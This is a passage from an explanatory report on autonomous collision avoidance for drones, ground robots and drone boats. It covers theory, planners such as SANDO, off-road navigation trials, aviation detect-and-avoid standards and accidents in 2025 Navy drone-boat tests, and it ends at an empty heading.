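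A drone needs room to steer around a tree. If it flies at 8 metres a second and accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second squared, it takes 0.8 seconds to move 1.6 metres aside and stop moving sideways. It travels 6.4 metres forward in that time, and there is about a 40 per cent chance that another tree stands in the way. The drone can try the other side or plan a curve through several gaps, but the faster it flies, the less it can bend its path between one tree and the next.

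### The critical speed

In *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2012) asked how fast a bird could fly through a random forest forever without hitting a tree. Their bird knows the position and size of every tree and can choose where to start, but it must fly at a constant speed and keep getting farther from its starting point.

Let *E*(*v*) be the event that the forest contains at least one endless, collision-free path that the bird can fly at speed *v*. The theorem states that there is a critical speed *v*<sub>c</sub> such that

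P(*E*(*v*)) = 1 if *v* < *v*<sub>c</sub>, and P(*E*(*v*)) = 0 if *v* > *v*<sub>c</sub>

Above the critical speed, the bird will eventually hit a tree, whatever algorithm plans its route.

The proof has two steps. Shifting the whole forest sideways shifts every path with it, so it can't create or destroy an endless path. In an *ergodic* forest, which roughly means one whose distant parts are almost independent of each other, any event unaffected by such shifts has a probability of either 0 or 1, so the probability that an endless path exists is 0 or 1 at each speed. That probability never rises as the speed increases, because the bird can follow at a lower speed any path it can fly at a higher one. It can therefore drop only once, at the critical speed.

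The result depends on the forest being ergodic. If a coin toss decided whether the entire forest was dense or sparse, the chance of an endless path could be one half at some speeds. The bird's ability to manoeuvre must also be the same everywhere in the forest.

In the paper's simplest model, the bird flies forward at a fixed speed and can move sideways up to a maximum speed. If the two speeds are equal, it can reach anything within a 90-degree cone ahead of it. If it flies forward five times as fast as it can move sideways, the cone narrows to about 23 degrees and contains far fewer gaps. Karaman and Frazzoli derived upper and lower bounds on the critical speed for this bird in a forest of equally thick trees placed like those in the example. Above the upper bound, the bird's chance of still flying falls exponentially with time. If that chance halved every minute, about one in 1,000 ten-minute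 flights would succeed.

The theorem does not rule out safe flight for a vehicle that can stop. Unlike the constant-speed bird, a quadcopter can slow down at a narrow gap, hover, turn back or climb above the trees. Even a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep moving, could avoid a collision by circling in a large clearing, because the theorem covers only paths that lead ever farther away. A short mission may also end before the predicted collision.

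Flying below the critical speed doesn't guarantee safety either. A safe path exists at those speeds, but Karaman and Frazzoli point out that a bird able to see only nearby trees may not be able to find it. The theorem also doesn't cover obstacles that an enemy has placed deliberately, such as a net across the only gap, which stops a drone at any speed.

### Too late to turn, too cautious to move

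A vehicle that can stop still has to start braking early enough. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes *inevitable collision states* as those from which every possible future path ends in a collision. A state includes velocity as well as position. For example, a drone that can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs 5 metres to stop from 10 metres a second. If it is flying at that speed towards a wide wall 4 metres away, no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. At 4 metres a second in the same place, it could stop in 0.8 metres.

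A planner therefore has to avoid these states as well as the obstacles. If nothing else moves, it can do this by keeping the drone slow enough to stop within the space its sensors have shown to be free. This doesn't work when obstacles move, because one could hit the drone after it stops. The planner then has to predict where each obstacle will go, or allow for everywhere it could go.

A planner that allows for every movement an obstacle could make can be left with no acceptable move, which roboticists call the *freezing robot* problem. For example, a person standing in the middle of a street 8 metres wide could walk in any direction at 1.5 metres a second. After one second, the person could be anywhere in a circle 3 metres across, which leaves 2.5 metres free on each side. After three seconds, the circle is 9 metres across and blocks the street. A robot that must keep clear of the whole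 circle will wait, even if the person has no intention of moving.

Looking only one second ahead would get the robot moving but wouldn't guarantee its safety after that second. Predicting that the person will stand still would also help, if the prediction is right. Waiting is often acceptable in a warehouse but can be dangerous under fire.

### Cardboard boxes at the BARN Challenge

Navigation should be much easier for ground robots that can stop, among obstacles that stay still. The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge tests such robots at an annual robotics conference. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first edition, held in Philadelphia. Each team wrote software for the same wheeled robot, which had a lidar and a top speed of 2 metres a second.

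The teams first competed in simulation, on 50 courses they had not seen. Temple University won that round with a score of 0.2415 out of a possible 0.25. For the finals, the organisers built three courses from about 200 cardboard boxes. Each had an obvious route that left only a few centimetres of clearance around the robot.

The organisers had planned to run the finalists' software unchanged. None of the three systems could finish any trial without a collision, so the organisers gave each team 30 minutes to adjust its software before each course. The University of Texas at Austin then succeeded in eight of nine trials, the University of Virginia in four and Temple in two. These figures overstate the success rates, because they count only each team's best three of five attempts on each course.

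The Texas team found that an error in the world model could look like a planning failure. During sharp turns, poor estimates of the robot's movement distorted its map and often prevented the planner from finding a route. The team corrected the estimates by combining lidar scans with measurements from the wheels. The half-hour of adjustment also mattered, but a robot entering an unfamiliar building in combat wouldn't have that time.

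*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) reports that teams in the competition's third edition had adopted new machine-learning approaches and were starting to converge on a few common practices. But in 2025, when the organisers introduced moving obstacles, every finalist used classical navigation without machine learning. The same happened in Vienna in 2026, when the organisers still considered navigation among tightly packed static obstacles far from solved. Few teams reach the finals, so this is weak evidence against machine learning, but it is good evidence that moving a slow robot between boxes remains difficult.

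### How SANDO bounds future movement

*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone planner, developed mainly at MIT, that is designed to guarantee safety among moving obstacles without making the drone freeze. It uses a lidar or a depth camera to build a map of small cubes, each marked as free, occupied or unknown. A tracker detects cubes that change from free to occupied, groups them into moving obstacles, and estimates the position and size of each obstacle.

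SANDO then finds a rough route. It penalizes paths near an obstacle but does not forbid all the space the obstacle might reach. If it did, the obstacle's next movement could put the drone inside a forbidden area, leaving no permitted starting point for a new route.

The strict rules apply at the next stage, when SANDO divides the planned flight into short pieces, usually five, and encloses each obstacle in a box that grows from one piece to the next. Let *h* be half the obstacle's width, *d* half the drone's width, *ε* an allowance for error, *w* the obstacle's maximum speed and *τ* the duration of each piece. For piece number *k*, half the width of the box is

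*h* + *d* + *ε* + *wkτ*

In MIT's flights with moving obstacles, the obstacles were about 0.3 metres across and the drone extended about 0.45 metres from its centre. The error allowance was 0.3 metres and the assumed maximum speed was 0.6 metres a second. If each piece of the plan lasted half a second, the box around each obstacle would be 2.4 metres wide for the first piece and 4.8 metres wide for the fifth. In an 8-metre-wide room, two obstacles side by side would leave a gap at first, but their boxes would close it by the end of the plan. The drone can use the gap while it is still certain to be open.

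Finally, SANDO fits a smooth path through the space outside the boxes. Each piece of the path is a curve controlled by four points, and if all four lie inside a region with no dents, the whole curve does too. Many earlier planners checked for collisions only at sampled moments. A drone flying at 5 metres a second, with samples a tenth of a second apart, travels half a metre between checks, which is far enough for its planned path to cross a pole undetected.

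On the real drone, the whole process took about 20 milliseconds among moving obstacles. If the planner can't find a new path, the drone follows the old one, which ends in a stop, and hovers there while the planner keeps searching.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for moving obstacles rests on five assumptions:

- No obstacle ever exceeds the assumed maximum speed.
- The error in each obstacle's estimated position stays within the allowance.
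- Each obstacle is no larger than the tracker estimates.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the tracker has missed is entirely within unknown space.

Under these assumptions, the path can't meet the obstacles because it stays outside the boxes and they stay inside. SANDO also enlarges the edges of unknown space, in case something comes out of it. Kardoudi (2026), in *MIT’s drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones*, describes the system as "guaranteeing collision avoidance without prior mapping". This guarantee holds only under the five assumptions and only until the current plan ends.

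The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee another plan will exist after that. An obstacle could move into the place where the drone has stopped. A longer plan would extend the guarantee, but the boxes would have more time to grow. In the hardest simulations with onboard sensing, the drone succeeded in four of ten runs when it planned 2 or 3 metres ahead, but in only one of ten when it planned 5 or 6.

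### The simulations and flights

The simulated drone had to cross about 100 metres of ground containing 50, 100 or 200 obstacles, roughly two-thirds of them moving. With 200 obstacles, there was one per 20 square metres, half the density of the random forest above. Each figure in the table is the percentage of ten runs in which the drone reached its goal without a collision. For the middle column, the researchers used the largest box for the entire plan instead of letting the box grow.

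| Obstacles | True positions, growing boxes | True positions, largest box throughout | Onboard sensing, growing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 100 | 30 | 40 |

The middle column roughly measures the freezing robot problem. The drone had the exact position of each of the 200 obstacles, but excessive caution often left it with no path. Growing boxes solved this in simulation. Three rival planners, also given accurate obstacle information, succeeded in at most 80 per cent of runs at that density.

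Once the drone had to find the obstacles itself, its success rate with the same planner fell to 40 per cent, mainly because it detected moving obstacles too late. The planner's earlier perfect record had depended on being given the obstacles' positions. The simulated depth camera faced forward and left much of the surroundings unseen, so a drone with an all-round lidar might do better.

The team also flew a real drone 18 times indoors with onboard lidar and computing, and it never hit anything. Six flights had only static obstacles, with speed limits of up to 6 metres a second. The other twelve included a walking person or one or more foam obstacles on wheels moving at about 0.5 metres a second. The results are encouraging, but a drone that crashed on one flight in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of completing twelve flights without a crash.

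Kondo and colleagues say the formal guarantee did not strictly hold on the real drone. The average error in the walking person's position was 0.43 metres, more than the 0.3 metres allowed. The drone also strayed from its commanded path, typically by 0.2 to 0.6 metres. It probably avoided collisions because it replanned often and the obstacles rarely moved in the worst possible way.

In one flight, the tracker first reported an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the drone's closest approach to it. For the next 2.5 seconds, 78 per cent of attempts to find a new path failed, compared with 6.6 per cent during the rest of the flight. The old path happened to be safe and the drone did not touch the obstacle, although the estimated positions implied that it had.

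### Smoke, hidden obstacles and pursuers

In thick smoke, SANDO would treat much of the area as occupied or unknown and might freeze because it could find no path. Drifting smoke could also look like a group of moving obstacles, each with its own growing box. The drone also used lidar to work out its own position, so bad scans could make it miscalculate where it was and stray from its planned path.

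SANDO handles some hidden obstacles well, such as a person stepping out from behind a wall. The enlarged edge of unknown space already allows for this, as long as the person moves no faster than the assumed maximum. A thin wire is more dangerous, because if the lidar misses it, the map may show the space as free. A parked lorry that starts to move is also a problem, because the planner treats it as static and gives it no growing box until the tracker detects the movement. If the drone sees the lorry only from behind, the tracker may also underestimate its length.

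A fast pursuer breaks the assumption about speed. The real flights used a maximum obstacle speed of 0.6 metres a second, less than half a normal walking pace. An attack drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 20 metres in half a second. If the operator set the maximum that high, the first box would be more than 40 metres wide and the planner would probably find no path. With the lower maximum, it might find a path but could not guarantee that the path was safe. Kondo and colleagues suggest predicting how fast obstacles will move to keep the boxes smaller. That should work for a vehicle on a road, but a pursuer can change course to defeat the prediction.

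The guarantee holds until the plan ends, even against a pursuer, as long as the pursuer stays below the assumed speed. The box contains every place the pursuer could reach, whatever its intentions. But the pursuer can keep closing in until SANDO finds no new path, then hit the drone as it hovers. Kondo and colleagues discuss an earlier method that avoids this by having the drone fly away from obstacles indefinitely, but the drone must be faster than every obstacle and have open space to escape into.

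## Why is avoiding collisions not enough in combat?

A planner such as SANDO is meant to keep a drone from touching anything, which is sometimes the wrong goal in combat. A ground robot may need to push through a hedge to stay out of sight, but it must not drive over a casualty whom its software has classed as a bump in the ground. It needs to know whether something is there, what it is and what to do about it. Obstacle avoidance relies mainly on the shapes and distances that sensors measure, and these mostly help the robot tell whether something is there.

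*An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (Marsal, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes software from a laboratory shared by France's defence AI agency and the engineering school ENSTA. The software estimates the ground surface and, in the published tests, treated anything more than 30 centimetres above it as an obstacle. Grass a metre tall therefore blocks the robot, even if the robot could drive through it. A wounded person lying flat may be less than 30 centimetres high, so the same rule could class that person as drivable ground. A lower threshold would protect more casualties, but it would also make the robot stop for shorter grass.

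The same problem arises with other common objects:

| Object | What the sensors measure | What else it could be | What the response depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall grass | A surface about a metre high | A hedge, or grass with a log in it | Whether this vehicle can flatten it, and whether it needs the cover |
| Ditch | A gap in the measurements | Ground hidden behind a rise | The vehicle's size and speed, and whether anyone is in the ditch |
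| Wire | A few faint points, or none | A twig, or a cable left by a drone | What the wire is attached to |
| Wounded person | A low mound | Sandbags or a dead body | Whether to stop, report, help or go round |
| Abandoned vehicle | A large box | A crewed vehicle or a decoy | Whether to pass it, push it aside or stay away |

Lidar can miss a thin wire. When it does detect one, the wire's shape and position may not show whether it is a fence wire or a tripwire, because both can have the same thickness and height.

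A robot that recognises an object must still decide how to respond to it. In *Autonomous Robots in the Fog of War*, written for IEEE Spectrum around 2011, the roboticist Lora Weiss complained that most advanced military drones could not tell a sleeping dog from a bush at noon. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but another of her examples still applies. An armed robot sentry that sees someone run out of a shop may correctly recognise a running person without being able to tell whether that person has robbed the shop or is trying to catch a bus. Weiss concedes that people may struggle with this too.

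A supply robot that drives round a wounded person has avoided a collision, but its unit might have wanted it to stop, report the position or carry the person back. If it is taking ammunition to troops under attack, a commander might want it to keep going. Measuring the casualty's shape more precisely would not determine which of these the robot should do.

### Tall grass and what it hides

Most measurements of off-road perception address the narrower question of whether a vehicle can drive over or through something. Rules based on shape are known to handle vegetation poorly. In *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments*, Ruetz, Lawrance and colleagues (2025) tested six navigation methods on forest courses with goals 20 and 40 metres away.

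A planner that treated every obstacle as rigid failed both courses, even with an operator's help. Two systems that had learned which obstacles the robot could push through completed both without help. One of them had learned on the robot itself, while an operator drove it into plants and recorded the collisions. In a separate trial, less than eight minutes of this training let the robot push through grass as high as its camera. Learning by driving into things is reasonable in a forest but dangerous on a roadside that may be mined.

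Training in the right environment mattered a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a model trained on industrial sites scored 0.70 there and 0.05 in dense forest. It failed the 40-metre course entirely.

In the French simulations, a human driver took the robot through high grass, but the software did not. The single-camera version reached its goal in nine of ten runs on a 20-metre course with no grass to avoid, but in only one of ten on a 30-metre course with grass. Most of the failures on the longer course happened near the goal, in front of the grass. The lidar version reached the goal in five to seven of ten runs on that course. All 18 runs with a real robot succeeded, though the researchers had set out the obstacles themselves.

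Treating all grass as passable would cause different failures. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) describes a real robot that had to cross a log hidden in tall grass. The lidar did not penetrate the grass, so the map showed the top of the grass but not the log. One controller treated the gap the log made in the grass as a drop and lowered the robot's front flippers, which slid under the log and trapped the robot. With a controller that did not use the map, the flippers stayed in their normal position and the robot crossed the log.

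*Verti-Arena* (2025), which describes an indoor test course, notes that whether something is an obstacle also depends on the vehicle. In *FLINT* (2026), Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues warn that a robot heavy enough to crush brush will label it passable, and that a smaller robot trained on those labels will wrongly treat the brush as passable too. They trained their own small wheeled robot partly on drives by a larger all-terrain vehicle, then tested four versions of its software on the same route of about 1.1 kilometres. The operator had to take over three to eight times per run, once because the robot was heading into high grass.

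The version trained on hand-drawn labels did best on a standard image set but needed seven interventions, while two versions that learned from where a vehicle had driven needed three each. Those are good results for a robot with one camera and no graphics processor, but they come from one route on one day. The robot averaged only about 0.6 metres a second during its longest run without help.

### Ditches, quarries and jumps

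A hole is harder to detect than a bush because there is nothing in it to reflect the laser. One team in an underground robot competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used software that looked for areas with no reflections (*STEP*, 2023). This produced many false alarms. When the robot turned a corner into a new room, for example, parts of the floor looked like holes because the lidar had not scanned them yet. The team made the software treat a gap as a hole only after the robot had observed it for long enough and from different positions. That reduces false alarms, but the robot has to spend time moving around near a possible hole.

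Maps made from the air can help. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), quarries that were difficult to detect from the ground showed up clearly in overhead lidar data. On another route, the robot's own sensors could not detect the flat ground beyond a levee, so a planner that relied on them sent the robot up the embankment and dangerously close to the water. A planner with the overhead data sent it around instead. In a war, however, an aerial survey won't show craters made after it was taken.

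Even a perfectly measured ditch has no fixed level of danger. A slow vehicle may get stuck at the bottom of a ditch that a faster one can jump. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, therefore give each patch of ground a cost that varies with speed *v*:

*T*(*v*) = *A* exp(−(*v* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²)

*A* is the highest cost, *μ* is the speed at which it occurs, and *σ* sets how quickly the cost falls as the speed moves away from *μ*. Suppose a ditch has *A* = 1, *μ* = 3 metres a second and *σ* = 1.5. The cost is 1 at 3 metres a second, 0.41 at 1 metre a second, and less than 0.01 at 8. With an ordinary map, which gives the ditch one high cost, the vehicle would take a detour at any speed. The researchers report that their method cut detours by 75 per cent without making the vehicle less safe.

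In training, the risk of rolling over made up 80 per cent of the cost, and travel time and energy made up 10 per cent each. These weights are reasonable for a test track. But the software estimates the cost from a map of heights, so soldiers sheltering in the ditch would only make it look shallower.

### RACER and its successors

In 2021, DARPA began a programme called RACER to make vehicles drive themselves off-road at useful speeds. According to its page on *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency*, military off-road software had lagged behind because the terrain is complex and vehicles need to cross it quickly. Early systems had trouble detecting obstacles far enough ahead. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reports that an older system, X-Racer, planned routes straight through distant obstacles because it had not yet detected them. A learned system predicted risks farther away and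 helped a vehicle complete a course at up to 12 metres a second.

The programme's final demonstrations were close to real missions. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes how, in October 2025, a driverless vehicle carried a rocket-projected explosive line used to clear a path through a minefield. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in a large exercise sent smaller driverless vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA says that retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks, and that robots could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. DARPA doesn't say how often the vehicles got stuck or hit something.

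*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) does give such figures. The team works at Carnegie Mellon University and Field AI, one of the companies that DARPA says grew out of RACER. They tested several versions of their software on a full-sized all-terrain vehicle, on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres. A version that did not fill in terrain hidden from the sensors needed four interventions, one of them for a collision. It treated an area out of view as easy to cross, and the vehicle got stuck in the vegetation there.

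Traffic cones on the trail caused a different problem, because there had been none in the training data. One version planned a path through them. Another, which used a hand-designed formula to assign penalties to terrain, did not distinguish them well enough from the tall vegetation alongside. The best version was more cautious about what it could not identify. Suppose a patch has an 80 per cent chance of being grass, with a penalty of 1, and a 20 per cent chance of being something solid, with a penalty of 10. Its average penalty is 2.8, but the average of the worst fifth of outcomes is 10. If a detour has a penalty of 5, a planner using the overall average would drive through the patch, while one using the worst fifth would take the detour.

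With this kind of caution, the vehicle had no collisions and needed one intervention. It averaged 4.49 metres a second, about 6 per cent slower than the same network without the caution. But one lap without a collision, like SANDO's 18 flights without a crash, is weak evidence of how often the vehicle would hit something. At one intervention every 1.4 kilometres, a reconnaissance trip of 12 to 15 kilometres would need about nine to eleven interventions, and nobody would be there to make them.

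Steering around an unrecognised object is safer only if the way round is less dangerous than the object. The cautious vehicle avoided the cones by leaving the trail and driving into the grass, which was the right choice on a test course. If engineers had put the cones there to mark the edge of a cleared lane through a minefield, leaving the trail could have destroyed the vehicle.

### When avoidance is the greater risk

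Stopping is usually safe on a test course, and researchers often count it as a success or a minor fault. When an enemy is watching, a vehicle that stops for 30 seconds in front of a bush gives an attack drone flying at 40 metres per second enough time to cover 1.2 kilometres.

A detour can be just as dangerous. Suppose a robot can cross 100 metres of tall grass at 2 metres a second or follow a 300-metre open track at 6, so that either route takes 50 seconds. A planner that considers only time and the risk of getting stuck will choose the track, where the enemy can see the robot throughout. Programmers can add a penalty for every second in the open, which would change the choice here. But to set the penalty sensibly, they need to know who is watching and from where, and the robot's obstacle sensors don't detect that.

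The sensors can also give the vehicle away. Marsal and colleagues list being easy to detect among lidar's disadvantages when a vehicle needs to be discreet. Radar has a similar problem. When the distance doubles, the signal reaching an enemy receiver falls to a quarter, but the echo returning to the radar from a small object falls to a sixteenth, because it spreads out on the way there and back. An enemy with a good receiver and a clear line of sight can therefore often detect the radar from well beyond the radar's own detection range. A camera emits nothing and uses about 2 watts, compared with 20 for a typical lidar, but the camera version handled high grass worst in the French simulations.

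Some missions require the machine to get close to something or hit it. Crowell (2026), in *The future of autonomy will integrate aerial and ground systems*, says that confirming a target often requires views from the last 50 to 100 metres, which drones can't safely maintain, and recommends sending ground robots. He runs a robotics company, so he has an interest in recommending robots, but a robot does have to get close to an abandoned vehicle to inspect its underside. An interceptor drone has to collide with its target or explode near it. If it followed the quadcopter's rule of moving away from anything within ten metres, it would break off its attack just before succeeding.

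Exempting the target from the avoidance rule works only if the machine can identify the target and keep track of it among similar objects. If it mistakes a friendly drone for the enemy one during the chase, the rule no longer stops it from hitting the friendly drone.

### How drones keep clear of aircraft

Avoiding other aircraft is simpler in one way, because a drone rarely needs to know another aircraft's purpose to keep away from it. Yet military drones flew for years without avoidance equipment, relying on controllers and separate blocks of airspace. In August 2011, an RQ-7 Shadow, a small American reconnaissance drone, collided with a C-130 transport over Afghanistan. The C-130 landed safely with a damaged wing.

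Larger drones had problems before they could enter shared airspace. Germany cancelled its Euro Hawk surveillance drone in 2013 after spending more than half a billion euros. Certifying it for civilian airspace would have cost hundreds of millions more, partly because it had no approved system for avoiding other aircraft. In the same year, the US Navy halted development of a sense-and-avoid radar for its Triton maritime drone after technical problems and delays. The radar was supposed to detect aircraft that did not broadcast their position. Triton's flight tests went ahead without it.

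Pilots have long had a duty to stay "well clear" of each other, but nobody had defined the distance, which left it to their judgement. A drone's software needs numbers. RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards, supplied them for larger drones in DO-365, which it first published in 2017 and has since revised. Under its main definition, a drone is no longer well clear if all of these are true:

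- The height difference is less than 450 feet.
- The two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

If *r* is the horizontal distance, *c* is the closing speed and *D* is 4,000 feet (about 1.2 kilometres), modified tau is (*r*² − *D*²)/(*rc*) while *r* is greater than *D*. Two aircraft meeting head-on at a combined 200 metres a second reach the 35-second limit when they are about 7.2 kilometres apart. The drone has to detect the other aircraft well before that to turn in time.

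Detection is fairly easy if the other aircraft is *cooperative*, meaning that its transponder replies to radio queries or broadcasts its position. If the drone fails to stay well clear, a collision-avoidance system provides a last defence. Airliners have used one called TCAS for decades, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Its successor is a family called ACAS X, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of instruction, and a computer works out in advance which action has the lowest penalty in each of a vast number of situations. In flight, the aircraft looks up its situation in the resulting table. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu for large drones and ACAS sXu for small ones. RTCA published the Xu standard in 2020 and the sXu standard in 2022.

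ACAS X partly avoids the problem that people can't write a rule for every situation, since nobody writes the entries in its table individually. But the table's quality depends on how well its model predicts the behavior of other aircraft, and engineers based that model on ordinary air traffic.

### Where the aviation rules break down

Combat aircraft often switch off their transponders because the signals would reveal them to the enemy. A drone must then find them with radar or cameras, and Triton's original radar could not do this. If the drone switches off its own transponder, other aircraft lose their easiest way of detecting it.

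The calculations also assume that aircraft don't turn too sharply. A jet flying at 200 metres a second in a 5 g turn can move more than 900 metres sideways from its original course in seven seconds, which uses up most of the 4,000-foot margin. A pilot trying to escape a missile may turn this sharply without warning, and an enemy trying to ram the drone will do so on purpose.

Even cooperative avoidance depends on both aircraft following the same set of instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one airliner crew to climb and the crew of a cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew obeyed, but the airliner's crew followed a controller who had told them to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Drones from different armies, or from different manufacturers in the same army, may have no shared instructions.

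Large numbers of drones cause trouble even if nobody is hostile. A common standard for small drones requires them to stay 2,000 feet horizontally or 250 feet vertically from crewed aircraft. Suppose drones had to keep the same distance from each other, and there was an average of one other drone per square kilometre at about the same height. Each drone would have an average of 1.2 others within that distance, and would be clear of all of them only about 31 per cent of the time. Shorter distances would help, but would leave less time to react. Climbing above the traffic would expose the drones to air defences, and there is little room to descend. TCAS gives no avoidance instructions below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where many small military drones spend their whole flight.

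### What avoidance does deliver

Collision avoidance is still useful because it reduces the operator's work. Kott, of the US Army Research Laboratory, told C4ISRNET in 2018 that steering a vehicle remotely took a lot of work even in fairly benign surroundings, and was exceedingly difficult in tunnels and rubble because the operator needed so much information. A robot that avoids nearby obstacles itself can send back less data and free its operator for other work. On the best of Bonilla and colleagues' runs, the robot drove itself for 99 per cent of the route. An operator steering for only 1 per cent of the distance could perhaps supervise several robots, provided they didn't all need help at once.

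Detect-and-avoid equipment makes it easier for drones to share airspace on the way to a mission, when most other aircraft have transponders and follow the rules. It would have helped Euro Hawk, which needed to cross civilian airspace to do its job.

The clearest military success in collision avoidance is probably the software that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014 to keep them from hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. Its designers ranked avoiding a crash third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. F-16 pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so the software waits until almost the last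 moment to take over and gives control back once the aircraft is safe.

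## How have autonomous vehicles performed in trials and in war?

Autonomous vehicles have done well in some trials and at a few narrow tasks in war, such as steering a drone through the last seconds of an attack. But people steered most of the boats and ground robots that have succeeded in combat. The US Air Force has more than a decade of experience with the F-16's ground-avoidance software, but evidence about newer machines comes mainly from unnamed officials and manufacturers. The officials tend to describe failures and the manufacturers tend to announce successes, and neither group usually gives the number of attempts.

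### Thirty boats in May 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software made by the American defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

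Idling is a sensible fail-safe for one boat in open water, but when many boats idled in the middle of the exercise, they became a potential hazard to other vessels. A single fault in the boats' shared software could also stop all 30 at once. If each boat instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the Navy would expect to tow in one or two, and the chance of ten or more failing would be about one in a million.

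Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests with wider* that, according to Anduril, "several" vessels needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises are the right place for such problems to appear because they combine systems built on different assumptions. That is a fair account of what tests are for, but in the Navy's routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

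Both sides therefore blame software. The sailors' warning suggests a wrong setting, but the fault could also have been a bad rule or a mismatch between Lattice and the boats' own controls. These accounts don't identify the rejected inputs, so they don't show which it was.

### The support boat in June

The next accident began with a mistaken command. On the afternoon of 23 June, towboats were pulling several drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California to test autonomy software from Anduril and L3Harris, another defence company. The boats were 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs) built by BlackSea Technologies. Their engines were in neutral, and their autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea.

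Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), describes how the autonomy mode came on in a drone boat running L3Harris's software while it was still tied to its towboat. The drone lurched forward, then sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The drone then turned back and came toward the towboat at speed. A second captain put his boat in the way, and a third boat picked up the man in the water. The episode lasted three minutes.

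In autonomy mode, the drone had to stay at least 80 metres away from every other object. This is a reasonable distance at sea, since a boat moving at 15 metres a second covers it in just over five seconds. But a boat on a towline shorter than 80 metres can't obey the rule. This is the clearest case of a brittle rule in the 2025 tests, and it resembles the case of the quadcopter trapped between the smoke and the imaginary edge. The rule does not explain why the drone turned back, however, because a boat trying to keep its distance should have moved away.

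Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee, and defended its software's record of controlling equipment from different manufacturers. Human error may have started the accident, but the design let one mistaken message disable the lock and gave the towboat captain no way to stop the drone.

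The Navy's early account was vaguer. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reported the Navy's statement that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. Manson answers that question but does not explain how the mode was switched on, which is different from removing the lock that blocked it.

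Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. The display should help with a problem that Patriot crews had in 2003, when an order to ready a launcher had a different effect in automatic mode. Neither change affects the 80-metre rule. Programmers could add an exception for towing, but someone would have to remember to switch it on when the boat is under tow.

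### The collision in July

A few weeks later, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stationary boat from the video as Saronic's Corsair and the other as a BlackSea GARC. The GARC hit a wave just before impact, then appeared to continue on its course.

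A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this collision and the June accident resulted from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This is a different problem from a jammed radio link. If one company's software orders a turn and another company's control system doesn't carry it out, the boat keeps going straight even though the avoidance rule worked.

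The source was anonymous and did not give a separate cause for each accident. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the programme's vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The pause suggests concern but does not show that L3Harris's software was running on either boat.

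Public accounts of the crash do not establish whether the GARC was running autonomously or by remote control. If a person was steering, the avoidance software may have had no part in the collision, even though a stationary boat should be one of the easier obstacles for it to avoid. If the software was steering, the cause could have been late detection, a bad rule or a command that never reached the rudder or engine. The Maritime Executive points out that people regularly cause collisions too. To compare people with the drone boats, investigators would need to know how many hours the boats had run as well as how often they had crashed.

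### Later successes at sea

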